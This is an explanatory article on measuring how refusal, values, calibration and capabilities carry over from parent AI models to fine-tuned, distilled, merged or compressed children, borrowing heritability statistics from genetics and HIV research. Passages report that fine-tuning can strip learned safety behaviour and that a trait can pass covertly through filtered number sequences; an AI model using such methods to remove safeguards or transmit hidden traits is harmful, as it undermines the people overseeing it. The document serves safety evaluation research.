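# Heritability of safety traits and capabilities in derivative AI models

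## Derivative models and what it means for one to inherit a trait

A derivative model is an AI model made from one or more existing models rather than trained from scratch. A company might take an open language model and train it further on its own customer-service transcripts. A hobbyist might then shrink the result until it runs on a laptop, and someone else might average its weights with those of a model that is good at writing code. The existing model is the parent, the new one is the child, and a chain of such steps is a lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces such family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models.

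Developers usually test original models for skill and safety before release. Whether the results also apply to a child or grandchild model depends on which of the parent's properties the new model keeps. Geneticists have spent a century working out how to measure something similar in plants and animals.

### How one model becomes another

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed code that uses them to turn text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The ways of making a derivative model differ mostly in what they do to the weights.

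Fine-tuning continues the parent's training on new examples. In full fine-tuning, the child starts as an exact copy, and each training step slightly adjusts all the weights to make the example text more probable. The child therefore takes as much storage as its parent. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the low-rank adapter, which uses fewer resources. It freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the parent has a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the child uses W₀ + BA. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the "rank") can be as low as one or two. B starts at zero, so the child is initially identical to its parent. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, this cut the storage needed for each child from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

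Distillation trains a "student" model on what a "teacher" model produces. The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, or it may train on text the teacher wrote. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that most recent language-model distillation uses the second method. If the teacher is a commercial model behind an interface, the student has only the teacher's text to learn from, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this case. No weights pass from teacher to student. The student's initial weights often come from another pretrained model, so a distilled model tends to have an ancestor besides its teacher.

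Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one set with no further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. It works mainly for models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the order of the units inside a network layer is arbitrary, so the units can be shuffled, and their connections rearranged to match, without changing what the network computes. Two networks with separate training histories have their units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights blends unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights keep their units in the same order. Their weights also stay close together, which limits the damage from averaging, because Song and Zheng's bound on that damage grows with the square of the distance between the models being merged.

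Quantization and pruning compress a model. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, for instance by rounding it to one of the sixteen values that four bits allow. Pruning removes weights, for instance those closest to zero. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) makes this distinction, and the review *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists lost accuracy at low precision as one of quantization's drawbacks.

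| Operation | What passes to the child | What the developer changes | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights, as a starting point | Potentially every weight | One |
| Low-rank adapter | All weights, frozen | A small trained addition | One |
| Distillation | Outputs: probabilities or text | The student's own weights | One or more teachers, plus the student's starting model |
| Merging | Weights of each parent | The mix | Two or more |
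| Quantization | All weights, approximately | Their precision | One |
| Pruning | The weights that remain | Which weights remain | One |

Some derivative models receive both weights and outputs from the parent model. This happens when a developer has a model write answers, keeps the good ones, and fine-tunes the same model on them.

### Refusal, values, calibration and capability

A trait is any measurable property of a model's behavior. Refusal means declining a request, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Values are the priorities that show in a model's choices. For example, a model drafting a factory schedule might give up some output to keep tired workers off dangerous machines. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a large number of answers, about 80% of them are right. Capability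 is what a model can do, which can be measured, for example, by the share of a set of algebra problems it solves.

A refusal and a missing capability can look alike in a model's outputs. A child model that produces gibberish when asked about nerve agents is harmless on that question, but it has not refused. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models can give incoherent replies to safety prompts and that automated graders score such replies unreliably.

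A derivative model's refusals also mean little unless they are compared with its parent's. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) scores each safety example by how much worse the fine-tuned model does on it than the original model, which separates the damage done by fine-tuning from the difficulty of the example. The paper also proves that a model can stay within a limit on average damage and still get worse on a nontrivial fraction of safety prompts.

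### Heritability is about differences

In its technical sense, heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that comes from variation in what its members inherited. *Heritability in the genomics era* (2008) traces this meaning to the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. It is narrower than the everyday meaning, in which a heritable trait is one that parents hand down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry, a trait is heritable only if it varies in the population and parents and offspring are more alike in it than randomly chosen individuals are. Heritability is a property of populations, not individuals, so a heritability of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation in a trait comes from inherited differences, not that a parent passes on 60% of the trait.

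The number of fingers on a human hand shows how much the two meanings can differ. Genes cause nearly everyone to grow five. Yet the philosopher Ned Block points out in *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996) that the heritability of finger number is almost certainly very low. Most people with fewer than five fingers lost them to accidents or to problems in the womb, so hardly any of the variation is genetic. Block also imagines a million clones of one man, raised in very different homes. Their test scores would differ, but the heritability of those scores would be zero because the clones have no genetic differences.

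The same thing can happen with models. Suppose a hundred parent models each refuse 90% of dangerous requests, and one child of each also refuses 90%. If repeated testing puts some of the children at 88% and others at 92%, that spread is noise. The parents passed on the trait as faithfully as possible, but there is no heritability to measure because the parents don't differ.

Heritability describes a population under particular conditions, so it changes when the conditions change. If developers fine-tuned those children on more varied data, the children would differ more for reasons unrelated to their parents, and the heritability of any trait the data affected would fall. Heritability also depends on the method of copying. In an experiment with evolving robot bodies, *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) plotted offspring traits, such as speed and number of limbs, against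 the average of their parents and took the slope of the fitted line as the heritability. One of the two schemes for encoding a robot's body gave higher heritability than the other for every trait.

### What carries over from biology

That robot experiment did not require biological genes. A slope of this kind requires descent, variation, and some resemblance between parent and child, and language models have all three. Developers often record which model they started from. Parents differ from one another, and so do the children of a single parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs along chains of derivation and found that models most resembled their immediate parents and were less similar to their grandparents, but could still be distinguished from unrelated models after two generations.

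The analogy also fails on the number of parents and how much each contributes. In sexual reproduction, an animal gets half its genes from each of two parents. A fine-tuned model has one parent, which Laufer and colleagues liken to asexual reproduction, while a merged model has two or more, in proportions the developer chooses.

The bigger difference from biology is in how mutations arise. Biological mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, whereas developers change models on purpose, and many developers have the same purposes. Laufer and colleagues found signs of this in the descriptive data attached to models, such as licenses, languages and task labels. Models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, while random mutation would make them resemble the parent more. This does not show that behavior, such as refusals or skills, drifts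 in the same way, but it is a reason to expect that children may depart from their parents in a common direction. Statisticians would have to track that shift separately from any weakening of the resemblance between particular parents and their children.

A model can also inherit a trait through text alone. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to prefer owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, discarded every reply that contained anything except digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then produced numbers to train the next one, and so on for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies, while the first generation mentioned them in 55.6% of its replies and the tenth in 21.1%.

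This result is striking but narrow. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three starting models because an unusually large share of those models' output survived the filter, so the rates may not be typical. Every student also began from the same weights as the first teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect disappears under full fine-tuning and weakens or vanishes when the student's standing instructions differ from those used in its training. Ordinary distillation, in which the text openly shows what the student is meant to learn, is more reliable but still lossy. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a small language model taught a child from its own samples, and the child learned a short program almost exactly but only part of the parent's knowledge.

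Inheritance between AI models is probably closer to human culture than to genetics. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, recount that early mathematical models of culture showed that a trait can appear highly heritable because parents teach it to their children, even with no genetic transmission. A strong resemblance between parent and child AI models is ambiguous in the same way. The trait may have passed through the parent's weights or through text the parent generated, or through neither if one company trained both models on the same safety data.

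### Do capabilities outlast safeguards?

The claim that most needs testing is that a model's derivatives inherit its capabilities more reliably than its safeguards. A good deal of evidence supports it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes learned safety behaviors as surprisingly fragile, since hostile fine-tuning can largely remove them and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports one explanation, which is that safety training often acts as a wrapper around capabilities that remain underneath. Further training could then damage the wrapper without affecting those capabilities.

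The same review describes a case that fits the claim poorly, in which the safeguard is a missing capability. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, and models with 6.9 billion parameters trained this way withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats.

Saying that capabilities are "more heritable" than safeguards can also mean two different things, and either can be true without the other. It can mean that the average level of a safeguard falls more from parents to children than the average level of a capability does. It can also mean that differences between parents predict differences between children less well for safeguards than for capabilities. The table gives invented refusal rates for three parents and one child of each, in the same order.

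| Parents refuse | Children refuse | Average | Differences between parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 75%, 90% | 60%, 75%, 90% | Unchanged | Fully kept |
| 60%, 75%, 90% | 30%, 45%, 60% | Falls from 75% to 45% | Fully kept |
| 60%, 75%, 90% | 75%, 75%, 75% | Unchanged | Gone |
| 60%, 75%, 90% | 40%, 40%, 40% | Falls from 75% to 40% | Gone |

A uniform 30-point drop is a serious loss of safety, but it does not reduce heritability in the geneticist's sense. Block retells Richard Lewontin's example of the same pattern, in which genetically varied seed corn grows in a uniformly poor nutrient solution. Every plant is short, but the differences in height among them are still entirely genetic.

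The distinction matters to anyone choosing a model to build on. If fine-tuning lowers every model's safety score by 30 points, the safest parent will still produce the safest child. If fine-tuning brings every child to 40% regardless of the parent's score, choosing a safer parent makes no difference, and effort is better directed at the fine-tuning.

The two statements also call for different experiments. Testing one model before and after fine-tuning can show a fall in the level of a trait, but not whether a safer parent would have produced a safer child. To find that out, an experimenter has to put many parents that differ in the trait through the same procedure. Parents that all refuse nearly every dangerous request would be of little use because they barely differ.

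## Choosing a statistic for inheritance

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes five parent models with the same procedure, then tests parents and children for refusals. Whether the children "inherited" their parents' refusals depends on which statistic the experimenter uses to summarize the results, and the usual statistics can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Five parents and their children

The parents refuse 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55% of dangerous requests, an average of 75%. The table shows four invented outcomes, each with one child per parent, listed in the same order as the parents. The children average 55% in all four.

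| Effect of fine-tuning | Children refuse (%) | Mean shift | Retention | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every child loses 20 points | 75, 65, 55, 45, 35 | −20 points | 73% | 1 |
| Every child keeps 73% of its parent's rate | 70, 62, 55, 48, 40 | −20 points | 73% | 0.73 |
| Every child ends at 55% | 55, 55, 55, 55, 55 | −20 points | 73% | 0 |
| Differences between parents double | 95, 75, 55, 35, 15 | −20 points | 73% | 2 |

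The mean shift is the children's average minus the parents' average. Retention is the children's average divided by the parents' average, here 55/75. Both answer the question of how much of a behavior survives on average. (Averaging each child's own ratio to its parent gives slightly different figures, 72% for the first row and 76% for the third, so a study should state which it uses.)

The parent–offspring slope answers a different question: if one parent refuses ten points more than another, how many more points does its child refuse? The formula is

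b = Cov(child, parent) / Var(parent).

In the first row, the parents differ from their average by 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 points, and so do the children. The products of each parent's deviation and its child's add up to 1,000, as do the squares of the parents' deviations, so the slope is 1. In the third row, every child is at the average, so the products and the slope are zero.

The fitted line, child = a + b × parent, links the two kinds of statistic. Dividing by the parents' average gives retention = b + a/(parents' average), which is 1 − 20/75 in the first row and 0 + 55/75 in the third. Both equal 55/75, so a low slope with a high intercept can give the same retention as a high slope with a negative intercept.

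The other two statistics need several children per parent, for instance children that differ only in the random seed of their training. A mixed model describes the score of child j of parent i as

score = overall mean + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where uᵢ is what all children of parent i have in common and eᵢⱼ is particular to one child. The variance share is Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e)). It answers how much of the spread among children goes with the parent they came from. The sibling correlation answers how alike two children of one parent are. In this simple model the two are the same number, and Mitov and Stadler (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating the Heritability of Pathogen Traits*, give the standard way to compute it:

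r = [(MSb − MSe)/n] / [(MSb − MSe)/n + MSe].

MSb is the mean square between families, MSe the mean square within them, and n the number of children in each family.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took seven models pretrained with different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them fourteen times. The ratio MSb/MSe was 125, so r = 124/(124 + 14), or 89.9%, which means that differences between parents accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well the 98 children generalized.

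The sibling correlation does not use the parent's own score, so it can detect differences between families that the slope misses. The same paper fine-tuned 266 parents, each from the point in pretraining where its held-out loss (its prediction error on data kept out of training) had reached almost exactly 0.960. Their children still fell into distinct tiers. A regression on the parents' loss would have had almost no variation to use, even though the choice of parent mattered a great deal. Similarly, two parents might both refuse 99% of dangerous requests and yet produce families that differ greatly in how safe they remain under further training.

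The e term can also be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five children for each combination of parent and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Differences between parents can't explain that gap, because the children had the same parent.

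### Why a single parent is enough

Geneticists split an individual's measured trait P into a genetic part G and an environmental part E. Broad-sense heritability is Var(G)/Var(P). Narrow-sense heritability is Var(A)/Var(P), where A is the part of G made up of gene effects that add together, excluding effects that depend on particular combinations of genes.

In a sexual species, a child gets half of each parent's genes, and shuffling breaks up most gene combinations. The covariance between one parent and its child is therefore half of Var(A), and the slope from regressing the child's trait on one parent's estimates half the narrow-sense heritability. Breeders either double that slope or regress on the average of both parents.

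A clonal organism passes on everything, combinations included. Bourrat (2022), in *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory*, works through what follows. If the child's genetic part equals the parent's, and E′ is the child's environment, then

Cov(child, parent) = Var(G) + Cov(G, E) + Cov(E′, G) + Cov(E′, E).

If the last three terms are zero, dividing by Var(P) leaves Var(G)/Var(P). The slope on a single parent is then the broad-sense heritability and does not need to be doubled.

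Fine-tuning resembles the clonal case. The pretraining experiment illustrates why inheriting whole combinations matters. A pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data. The experimenters crossed the initial weights and data orders from ten seeds, making ninety new combinations. A seed's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other initial weights. A good seed's advantage seemed to come from the pairing, though each combination had only one pretraining run. A fine-tuned child inherits the result of the whole pairing.

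The three extra covariance terms can make the slope misleading. Bourrat imagines genetically identical plants, some in rich soil and some in poor soil, whose offspring grow in the same soil as their parents. Tall plants have tall offspring, so the slope is positive, but the genetic variance is zero. Safety data that one company uses on both a parent model and its child acts like shared soil. If another company uses weaker data for both of its models, the slope will be positive even if nothing passed through the weights.

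There is a further complication, which is that fine-tuning changes what it passes on. Bourrat's general definition allows for this by writing heritability as a product:

heritability = β × Var(I)/Var(P).

Here I is the part of the trait that belongs to the individual rather than to its surroundings, and β is the slope of the child's I on the parent's. For models that an experimenter has tested precisely, Var(I)/Var(P) is close to 1, so the parent-child slope mostly measures β, the faithfulness of transmission. If fine-tuning lowers the trait by the same amount in every lineage, or adds random changes unrelated to the parent's level, β stays at 1 and the parent-child slope still equals the broad-sense heritability. If fine-tuning shrinks or magnifies the differences between parents, the slope no longer equals the heritability. The slope of 2 in the table's last row, for example, cannot be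 a heritability, because heritability is a share of variance and cannot exceed 1.

### What HIV researchers found

The closest biological precedent for measuring inheritance in models is probably research on HIV, which treats the person who transmits the virus as the parent and the person who catches it as the child. The trait usually measured is set-point viral load, the fairly stable amount of virus in the blood during the first years of infection, which predicts how soon AIDS develops. Researchers wanted to know how much of the variation in this trait comes from the virus rather than the patient. *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability* (Blanquart, Wymant and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier estimates of the virus's share ranged from 6% to 59%.

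Part of that range came from disagreement about who counts as a parent. Bachmann, Turk and colleagues (2017), in *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait*, used data from a large Swiss patient cohort. They usually could not tell who had infected whom, so they looked for pairs of patients with similar viral sequences. They tried twelve definitions of "similar", which gave 45 to 380 pairs and slopes of 8% to 46%. For the closest pairs, with a genetic distance under 0.5%, the slope was 32% to 46%. They consider these figures the most credible, because the method assumes that both patients carry the same virus and looser pairs have had more time to diverge. However, there were few such close pairs, so the statistical error was large.

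Studies of language models must choose which ancestor to compare a model with. A model's documentation may list the original base model, an intermediate fine-tune, or both. If each intermediate step weakens the resemblance, a regression on the base model will give a lower slope than a regression on the immediate parent. Both slopes are valid, but they shouldn't be presented as estimates of the same quantity.

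Bachmann and colleagues also ran a mixed model that treated each pair as a group, and in simulations it gave nearly the same heritability as the slope. Its advantage is that it can include larger clusters and adjust for other influences. Adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, transmission route and treatment center changed the Swiss estimates by no more than about two percentage points. In another simulation, randomly swapping donor and recipient made no difference.

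That last result probably doesn't carry over to models, because it requires that there be no systematic change from donor to recipient. In the first row of the table above, every child scores exactly 20 points below its parent, and the slope is 1. But if an analyst groups each parent with its child and applies the formula for r, the result is only 0.43, because the formula counts the 20-point drop as disagreement within the group. Adding a generation term (parent or child) to the mixed model accounts for the drop and raises r to 1. Anyone who groups parents with children needs to include that term, which requires knowing which model came first.

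Mitov and Stadler studied a different source of disagreement, changes after transmission. The virus keeps evolving in both patients, so they no longer carry the same strain by the time doctors measure it. In a simulated epidemic without selection, the ordinary donor–recipient slope was 0.25 too low on average. Using the values from just after transmission reduced the error to 0.01. The equivalent for models would be a parent that its developer has updated since the child was made. A study should test the version the child came from, which may be difficult if that version was only ever available through a commercial interface.

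### When a family tree helps

A regression on pairs ignores everyone who isn't in a pair. Tree-based methods use the whole family tree, and in exchange they have to assume something about how the trait changes along the branches. The older assumption is Brownian motion, in which the inherited value g takes random steps with no preferred direction and can wander arbitrarily far. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model adds a pull toward a long-run value θ:

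dg = α(θ − g)dt + σdW.

The second term is the random wandering, and α sets the strength of the pull. When α = 0, the model reduces to Brownian motion.

The choice of model can change a heritability estimate threefold. Mitov and Stadler fitted two models to data from 8,483 British patients with HIV. Brownian motion gave a heritability of 0.06 to 0.08, in line with the 5.7% that *The Contribution of Viral Genotype to Plasma Viral Set-Point in HIV Infection* had found in the same data. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model gave 0.21, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.29. The estimates differ because the models make different predictions about how fast relatives stop resembling each other. For two patients at genetic distance d, the fitted Brownian model predicts a correlation of about 0.08 − 0.36d, which is nearly flat over the relevant range. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model predicts about 0.21 × exp(−28.78d),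 which starts higher and drops steeply. The observed correlations also dropped steeply. In a check that didn't depend on either model, Mitov and Stadler took the 116 pairs with practically identical virus and got 0.16 from the sibling-type correlation and 0.22 from a rank correlation.

Blanquart and colleagues found a similar gap in patients from five European countries. Among 1,581 patients with subtype B, the dominant strain in Europe, heritability was 31% (interval 15 to 43%) under the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model and 17% (8 to 26%) under Brownian motion. The two models fit the data about equally well, so the higher figure rests partly on the argument that viral load does not wander without limit. It also depends on how they measured viral load, since a single standardized test on the same blood sample as the viral sequence gave 31%, while the traditional average over several clinic visits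 gave 21%.

Assuming a pull toward a common value seems natural for refusal rates, because they have a floor and a ceiling and popular fine-tuning datasets may push them toward similar levels. But a positive value of α, the strength of this pull, would not show that developers were steering models toward a target. Mitov and Stadler got positive values even in simulations without selection, because α also reflects the loss of resemblance over time.

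Trees are most useful when the true parents are missing, or when a study covers several generations and the same model appears as both child and parent. If a study has many documented parents with children one step away, the slope needs fewer assumptions and is easier to check. Trees may also be incomplete. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes how to infer them without access to weights, using only the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts. A child inherits some of its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples, which reveals the direction of descent. The paper tests this method on 25 trees.

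### Problems particular to models

Making hundreds of children from one popular model is easy, but it adds little information about parents. In the pretraining experiment, 98 children came from seven parents, so a slope would have to be estimated from only seven parent values. When siblings correlate at r, the usual correction divides the number of children by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of children per parent. Here that gives 98/(1 + 13 × 0.899), or about eight independent observations.

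Treating children of the same parent as independent makes results look far more certain than they are. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated the same problem in benchmark scores and found that the correct standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one. The gap was larger when clusters were bigger or their members more similar. For the 98 children, the factor would be about 3.6. An analyst can average the children of each parent before fitting the slope, or resample whole families when computing error bars. The parents may still not be independent, because many descend from the same few base models.

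A heritability estimate from a few pairs can be very imprecise. *A Strong Case for Viral Genetic Factors in HIV Virulence* lists a study of 24 American pairs that estimated heritability at 0.55, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.78.

**The slope is hard to estimate when parents barely differ.** Suppose children's scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of five points. With the five parents from the table, which span 55 to 95%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.16, small enough to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0. With parents at 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99%, it is about 1.6, too large to tell those slopes apart. It is more accurate to report the slope as unknown than to write "no significant relationship", which readers can easily take as evidence that safety isn't inherited.

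A narrow range of parents is a worse problem for the variance share, because it changes the quantity itself. If the true slope is 1 in both groups, transmission is equally faithful, but the parents account for 91% of the children's variance in the wide group (250 out of 275) and 9% in the narrow group (2.5 out of 27.5). Noise in the parents' test scores also biases the slope toward zero, and this bias is also most serious when the parents' scores are close together.

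A merged model has more than one parent, so no single parent's score can go on the horizontal axis. If the merge is an equal average of two unrelated models and its trait score is also the average of theirs, the slope on one parent's score is one half, as in sexual species. An analyst can instead regress on the average of the parents' scores, weighted by their proportions in the merge, or fit a separate slope for each parent. Separate slopes require many merges and are hard to estimate when the parents resemble each other, as models fine-tuned from the same starting weights usually do.

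In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), Tamura, Yano and colleagues handled merges in a dataset of 2,934 public models, although they aimed to predict benchmark scores rather than estimate heritability. The simpler of their two methods predicts a model's result on a question by averaging the results of its close relatives. The other represents each model as a list of numbers and penalizes the squared distance between models linked by fine-tuning or merging. Using family links raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods without them.

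This is good evidence that relatives resemble each other in capability. It is weaker evidence of transmission, because the links don't distinguish parent from child. Averaging relatives would also be predictably wrong for a trait that falls in every generation. If fine-tuning lowered every model's refusal rate by 20 points, a prediction from the parent alone would be 20 points too high each time.

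### Comparing a safeguard with a capability

The claim that capabilities are more heritable than safeguards compares two traits, and heritability is poorly suited to such comparisons. The biologist David Houle has argued since 1992 that dividing inherited variance by total variance, as heritability does, hides how large the inherited differences are. A trait can have large inherited differences and still have a low heritability if its other sources of variation are much larger.

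Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011), in *Heritability is not Evolvability*, compare total variance to a rubber ruler that stretches when it measures something large. They instead divide the inherited variance by the square of the trait's mean, which expresses inherited differences in proportion to the trait's typical size. They collected 1,465 pairs of estimates of the two measures from published studies of plants and animals, and one measure explained only about 1% of the variation in the other. The two measures could even rank traits in opposite orders. Linear body measurements had a median heritability of 0.35 and a mean-scaled variance of 0.09%, while life-history traits such as fertility and survival had 0.16 and 0.95%.

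Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, repeated the comparison with more data and got a somewhat stronger but still weak correlation of 0.24. They also confirmed the likely reason, which is that traits with more inherited variance tend to have more of every other kind of variance, with a correlation of 0.73.

This could distort a comparison between models. Suppose differences between parents contribute a variance of 100 to their children's refusal rates, and training and testing noise contributes another 100. For accuracy on a math test, the figures are 4 and 1. The variance share is 50% for refusals and 80% for accuracy, so accuracy looks more heritable. But the inherited differences have a standard deviation of ten points for refusals and only two for accuracy, so someone choosing between parents has much more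 to gain on refusals.

Mean scaling also has a serious weakness for safety scores, because it makes sense only for traits with a meaningful zero and a natural direction. *Stay in shape*, a study of a clonal snail, could compute it for shell length but not for measures of shell shape centered on zero. A score for political leaning that runs from −1 to 1 would have the same problem. Rates have a meaningful zero but no natural direction, since the same answers can be scored as refusals or as compliance. If models refuse 90% of requests on average and comply with 10%, an inherited variance of 25 gives a mean-scaled variance of 25/8,100, or 0.3%, for refusals and 25/100, or 25%, for compliance.

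Retention also changes when the scale is reversed. In the five-parent example, refusals fell to 73% of their earlier level, while compliance rose from 25% to 45%, which is 180% of its earlier level. The slope stays the same because reversing the scale reverses the scores of both parents and children. The slope and the mean shift in points are therefore safer than either ratio for comparing a safeguard with a capability, and publishing the raw variances alongside them lets readers calculate the rest.

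### Lewontin's objection

Richard Lewontin thought dividing up variance was close to useless for understanding causes. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, he gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. Genes and environments work together in the second way. Lewontin objects that splitting up the variation in a population, which seems to avoid this problem, gives a result that holds only for that population.

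The objection applies to models too. Suppose the children of parent A refuse 90% of dangerous requests after training on dataset X and 20% after training on dataset Y, while the children of parent B refuse 70% and 40%. A is the safer parent by 20 points if all developers use X, and B is safer by the same margin if they all use Y. If half use each, both families average 55% and the parent's share of the variance is zero, even though the choice of parent changes the refusal rate by 20 points under either dataset. Lewontin accepted one exception, in which the differences between genotypes are the same in every environment, but he thought researchers assumed this far more often than they had evidence for it.

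Instead, he wanted the norm of reaction, a table showing how each genotype turns out in each environment. He considered this impossible for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. But an experimenter can fill in the table for language models by fine-tuning exact copies of several parent models on different datasets.

Researchers already use parts of such a design. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where models' cognitive biases come from, repeated fine-tuning with three seeds and kept everything else constant to distinguish real differences from training noise. Vo and colleagues' experiment on preferences passed through lists of numbers included a lineage that started from a neutral parent. Any change that also appeared in that lineage would have come from the procedure, not from the parent's preference.

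Bourrat defends the causal reading of heritability on similar grounds. On the account of causation he uses, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. A relationship that holds only in certain conditions is still causal, but it is less stable than one that holds in many. This seems a fair answer to Lewontin when an experimenter assigns the fine-tuning, but it is weaker for models collected from a public platform, where developers choose both the parent and the data. Someone who wants a model that never refuses may pick a parent that already refuses little and then train away the remaining refusals. That choice makes Cov(E′, G) positive in Bourrat's equation, so the slope comes out too high. Assigning datasets to parents at random removes this bias, but the results still depend on the conditions tested. An experiment with ten parents and five datasets can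 rank the parents under those five, but a sixth dataset might reverse the order.

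## Measuring refusals, values, calibration and capabilities

Estimates of heritability depend on each model's score, which in turn depends on which prompts researchers pick, how they collect the model's answers and how they grade them. Each of these choices can make a trait look more or less heritable than it is. Such errors probably affect safety traits more than capabilities, because grading harm takes more judgment than checking the answer to a math problem.

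### Refusals and harmful answers

The refusal rate is the share of dangerous requests that a model declines, and the harmful-response rate is the share to which it gives a harmful answer. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can also change the subject or produce nonsense. The judge that grades the answers is usually another language model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had judges sort answers into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text, and counted only compliance as harmful. *DataShield* (2026) instead uses a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 and counts 4s and 5s as unsafe, so a child model whose answers slip from 1 to 3 has the same unsafe rate as its parent.

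Neither rate shows why a model stopped refusing. Cao and colleagues point out that the model may no longer distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, or may still distinguish them and answer anyway.

A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes the two best-known tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, which use harmless prompts with risky-sounding wording, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A low over-refusal rate can also mean that a model lacks guardrails, which is how *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) explains the rate of only 1.33% it reports for the base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. If a child refuses fewer harmless requests than its parent, researchers can tell only from its answers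 to dangerous requests whether it has become better at distinguishing the two kinds of request or has stopped refusing altogether.

Over-refusal is also hard to grade. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes an answer that declined part of a request but offered safe alternatives. Under OR-Bench's grading instructions it counted as a refusal, though it was arguably helpful. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts such partial refusals separately. A single refusal rate also hides instability, since a model may accept a harmless request but decline a paraphrase of it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) addresses this problem.

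### Values, confidence and skill

A value score usually comes from dilemmas that force a choice between two options. In the factory example, the score could be the share of schedules that put the workers' safety ahead of output. A model that always picks the first option will score 50% if the protective option comes first half the time. A model that weighs the options and is evenly divided will also score 50%. Presenting each dilemma in both orders distinguishes the two models. Varying the stakes also helps, because the amount of output at which a model changes its choice is more informative than a single yes or no. Even a careful score measures what the model chooses in a written dilemma, which may differ from what it does when it runs the factory.

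The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

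| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the formula ignores the direction of the error. An overconfident parent and an underconfident child can therefore have the same ECE. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

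Small tests inflate ECE because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so they don't cancel out. If answers fall evenly into ten groups with accuracy near 70%, a perfectly calibrated model will score about 0.11 on average with 100 answers and about 0.01 with 10,000. Parent and child models therefore need tests of the same size.

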